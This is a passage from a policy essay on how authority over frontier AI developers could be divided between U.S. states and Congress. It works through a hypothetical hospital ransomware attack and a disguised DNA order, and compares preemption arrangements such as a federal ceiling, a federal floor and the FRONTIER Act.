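Ball and Rozenshtein's worry about timing has held up better. AI companies plan their investments years ahead, so a bad early rule could do damage that Congress can't easily undo. Bullock agrees that early rules can lock in mistakes, but thinks early preemption carries the same risk. His evidence in *AI Federalism* is the history of electricity. Towns regulated the industry first, and states began to take over in 1907. Congress put wholesale sales between states under federal regulation only in 1935,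 about fifty years after electricity first reached American homes. Nobody in the 1880s could have sensibly divided authority that way, because power plants could then serve only customers within a few miles.

In 1927 the Supreme Court held that Rhode Island could not set the price of electricity that a local company sold to Massachusetts, and that only Congress could regulate such a sale. These sales then went unregulated for eight years. The Court replaced that strict rule with case-by-case balancing in 1983, but the episode shows that a regulatory gap doesn't by itself give a state the power to fill it.

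The present gap will probably last for a while. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in frontier safety but says that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Alan Butler, the head of the privacy group EPIC, and Fiefia told the December panel that they did not expect a comprehensive AI law within a year. Lau and colleagues note that states may move faster, since Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November.

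### A hospital attack and a DNA order

Suppose it is March 2027 and Congress has passed no frontier AI law. A large developer in San Francisco has released a new model. A criminal abroad uses it to find an unknown flaw in the remote-access software of a hospital in Buffalo, then directs the model step by step through an attack that locks the patients' records. In the same week, a customer in Fresno with no federal funding asks the model to help disguise a dangerous DNA sequence and orders the DNA from a company in Massachusetts.

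| Link in the chain | State lever | Federal lever |
|---|---|---|
| Training | California can penalise a developer that breaks its own safety framework | No binding safety rule for frontier models |
| Testing before release | Access to documents, but not to the model | CAISI and classified tests, if the developer agrees |
| Release | Published report on the model | Export controls |
| Customers' use of the model | Promises in the framework; general state law | Laws against computer crime and biological weapons |
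| Hospital's defences | New York's hospital cybersecurity rule | HIPAA security rule |
| DNA order | California's screening law | Screening policy for buyers with federal funding, in full effect from October 2027 |
| Reporting | Hospital tells the state health department within 72 hours | HIPAA notice within 60 days if the attack exposed patient data; report to CISA once its rule is in force |
| Emergency response | Moving patients, National Guard, quarantine | FBI, CISA and CDC help; vaccines and drugs |

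Testing offers the best chance of preventing both events. CAISI's staff could test the model with reduced safeguards and find that it was good at disguising DNA. They could warn the developer, but it would not have to act on the warning. California and New York would see only what the developer published about its tests. The states could require more detail, but they could not easily discover a danger that the developer had missed.

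When a developer releases a model, the Commerce Department could use export controls, as it did against Anthropic's Fable 5. These controls target foreigners, so they would apply to a criminal abroad but not to a customer in Fresno. The customer would lose access only if the developer had to withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did.

Once the model is on sale, neither the federal government nor California specifically requires the developer to watch for customers who are planning attacks. If the developer promised such monitoring in its safety framework and didn't do it, California could seek a penalty. If the developer made no such promise, the state would have to rely on a general law not written with this situation in mind.

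States have more power over organizations closer to the harm. New York's hospital rule could not reveal an unknown flaw, but a good response plan could shorten the shutdown. The state could press the remote-access company for better security only through the hospital's contract.

State law adds most in the case of the DNA order. Because the customer is in California, the Massachusetts supplier must follow the 2024 federal screening framework, which California has made compulsory. The supplier has to check the customer as well as the sequence, so it might stop the order even if its software missed the disguised sequence. If the customer lived in Reno, no law would require the supplier to screen the order. But California's rule depends on software that can recognise disguised sequences, and the new policy gives the job of testing such software to the federal government, which has the expertise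 to make the rule work.

The comparison is weakest on reporting. The developer would probably not have to file an incident report with California about either event. A person directed the hospital attack throughout, and the damage would be far below $1 billion. SB 53 covers the danger of expert-level help with a biological weapon, but it requires developers to report harm from that help only once the harm reaches catastrophic scale. The quarterly risk summaries wouldn't cover these events either, because they concern the developer's internal use of its models, and both users were customers.

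The hospital would report to the state health department in New York, and the DNA company might alert law enforcement. Nobody is required to tell the health department or law enforcement that the same model was involved in both events. The FBI might eventually hear about both, but it would have to ask the right questions to connect them.

A state could fix much of this without access to secrets or a laboratory. It could require developers to report whenever they learn that a customer has used their model in a serious attack or tried to get help with a pathogen, even if nobody has died. The FRONTIER Act would require some of this reporting. According to the sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would have to report catastrophic risks arising from their models and critical safety incidents. The Fresno order might qualify, but a ransomware attack on one hospital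 probably would not.

If the attacks succeeded, states and the federal government would divide the response much as they did in Saint Paul and in the pandemic. New York would move patients and could send in the National Guard, while the FBI looked for the criminal. If the customer in Fresno started an outbreak, California could quarantine people, but it would need the federal government for a new vaccine.

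### Four ways to divide the work

Congress has at least four plausible ways to divide authority over developers, and it could combine some of them. The table compares what each would let a state do after the events in the example.

| Arrangement | Who sets developers' duties | What a state could change afterwards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ceiling | Congress | Its hospital and DNA rules | States cannot respond if federal rules prove too weak |
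| Federal floor | Congress and the states | Its own duties for developers, if they are stricter than federal ones | States may still add duties that conflict |
| Replacement of matching state laws | Congress on the subjects it regulates, states on the rest | Developer duties on subjects that Congress left alone | Disputes about what counts as a match |
| Federal standards enforced by states | Congress | Nothing in the standards, but it could sue a developer that broke them | States cannot strengthen a poor standard |

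A federal ceiling answers Ball and Rozenshtein's objections most completely, because voters everywhere are represented in Congress and developers would have one set of rules. Bullock objects mainly that a broad ceiling would block laws nobody has written yet. He expects AI's risks to become harder to deny, and states to respond from 2027 to 2029 with laws that were politically impossible in 2026. The June draft would have blocked any of those laws that regulated development.

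Bullock thinks the draft would also almost certainly have preempted a Texas law against developing AI systems that impersonate children while describing sexual conduct. The draft contained no comparable federal rule. He calls it the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety, but concludes that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

Bullock also criticises opponents who reject the draft outright. He argues that without a statute, the executive branch will improvise its response to each dangerous model, as it did with Fable 5.

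Bullock's preferred compromise is for Congress to preempt only the state laws that a matching federal law replaces. If Congress protects whistleblowers at AI companies, for example, it could preempt state AI whistleblower laws and nothing else. He would also have the preemption expire, perhaps after two years, so that Congress had to reconsider it as the technology changed. Ball has moved some way towards this position. By late 2025 he was proposing a mandatory federal transparency law in exchange for preempting four categories of state law for three years. Bullock thought one of the categories was too broad but the overall trade was about right.

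The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say that it "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". The subjects match reasonably well, but the preemption also affects companies that the Act would not require to have a safety framework. According to the sponsors' summary, a developer would need a federal framework only if it had more than $50 million in revenue *and* had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A developer with $600 million in revenue and $900 million in such spending would therefore need a framework under California's SB 53 but not under the federal Act. Section 9 as introduced would stop California from enforcing its requirement.

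The same problem affects audits. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need ongoing outside assessment of whether their precautions were adequate. Other developers classed as "large" would need only a yearly check that they had met their own obligations. The outside assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which is very close to the judgment that Ball and Rozenshtein want the whole country to make. No state could require that assessment of a company if Congress didn't.

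Weinberg wants Congress to set a federal floor of minimum rules for existential safety, national security and harm that crosses state lines, and let states go further. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave any direct contradictions to ordinary conflict preemption. If Congress did match them, most states would have little reason to add more, and developers would face nearly uniform rules at first. Schruers told the panel that the goal is a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". A strong floor might give the industry much of that harmony, but it wouldn't guarantee that the harmony would last.

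A floor also fails to answer the democratic objection at its strongest point, because California could still order a model offline for everyone. Congress could address this by setting a floor for disclosure, audits and incident reports, but letting only the federal government order a model withdrawn. This split fits the objections better than a single rule for every duty would. Its weakness is that a state would have to rely on the Commerce Secretary to act in time.

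States could enforce federal standards, as they already do when they license radioactive materials under agreements with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The FRONTIER Act would give state attorneys general a similar role. For this, a state would need good lawyers, but not an agency able to write technical rules. If the developer in the example had hidden an incident, New York could sue even if the Justice Department chose not to.

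The arrangement fails if the federal standards are late or weak. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If the requirements came as late as the federal DNA screening policy did, state attorneys general would have less to enforce.

Fiefia would divide authority by type of risk. The federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the states would keep children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. This division of responsibility is sensible, but it doesn't sort developers' duties very well. A ransomware attack on one hospital is a crime that a state can investigate, while the same attack on two hundred hospitals is a national catastrophe, yet the developer would have to run the same test to find out whether its model could help with either.

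Fiefia's own Utah bill suggests a more useful distinction, between requiring companies to disclose their safety plans and judging whether their models are safe. Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026) reports that he told a committee the bill would not touch development or micromanage algorithms. He wanted companies to "tell us how you're going to keep the public safe" and to report incidents. Utah could require this without classified evidence and without changing the model for anyone in another state, but it could not determine from the answers whether the model was safe.
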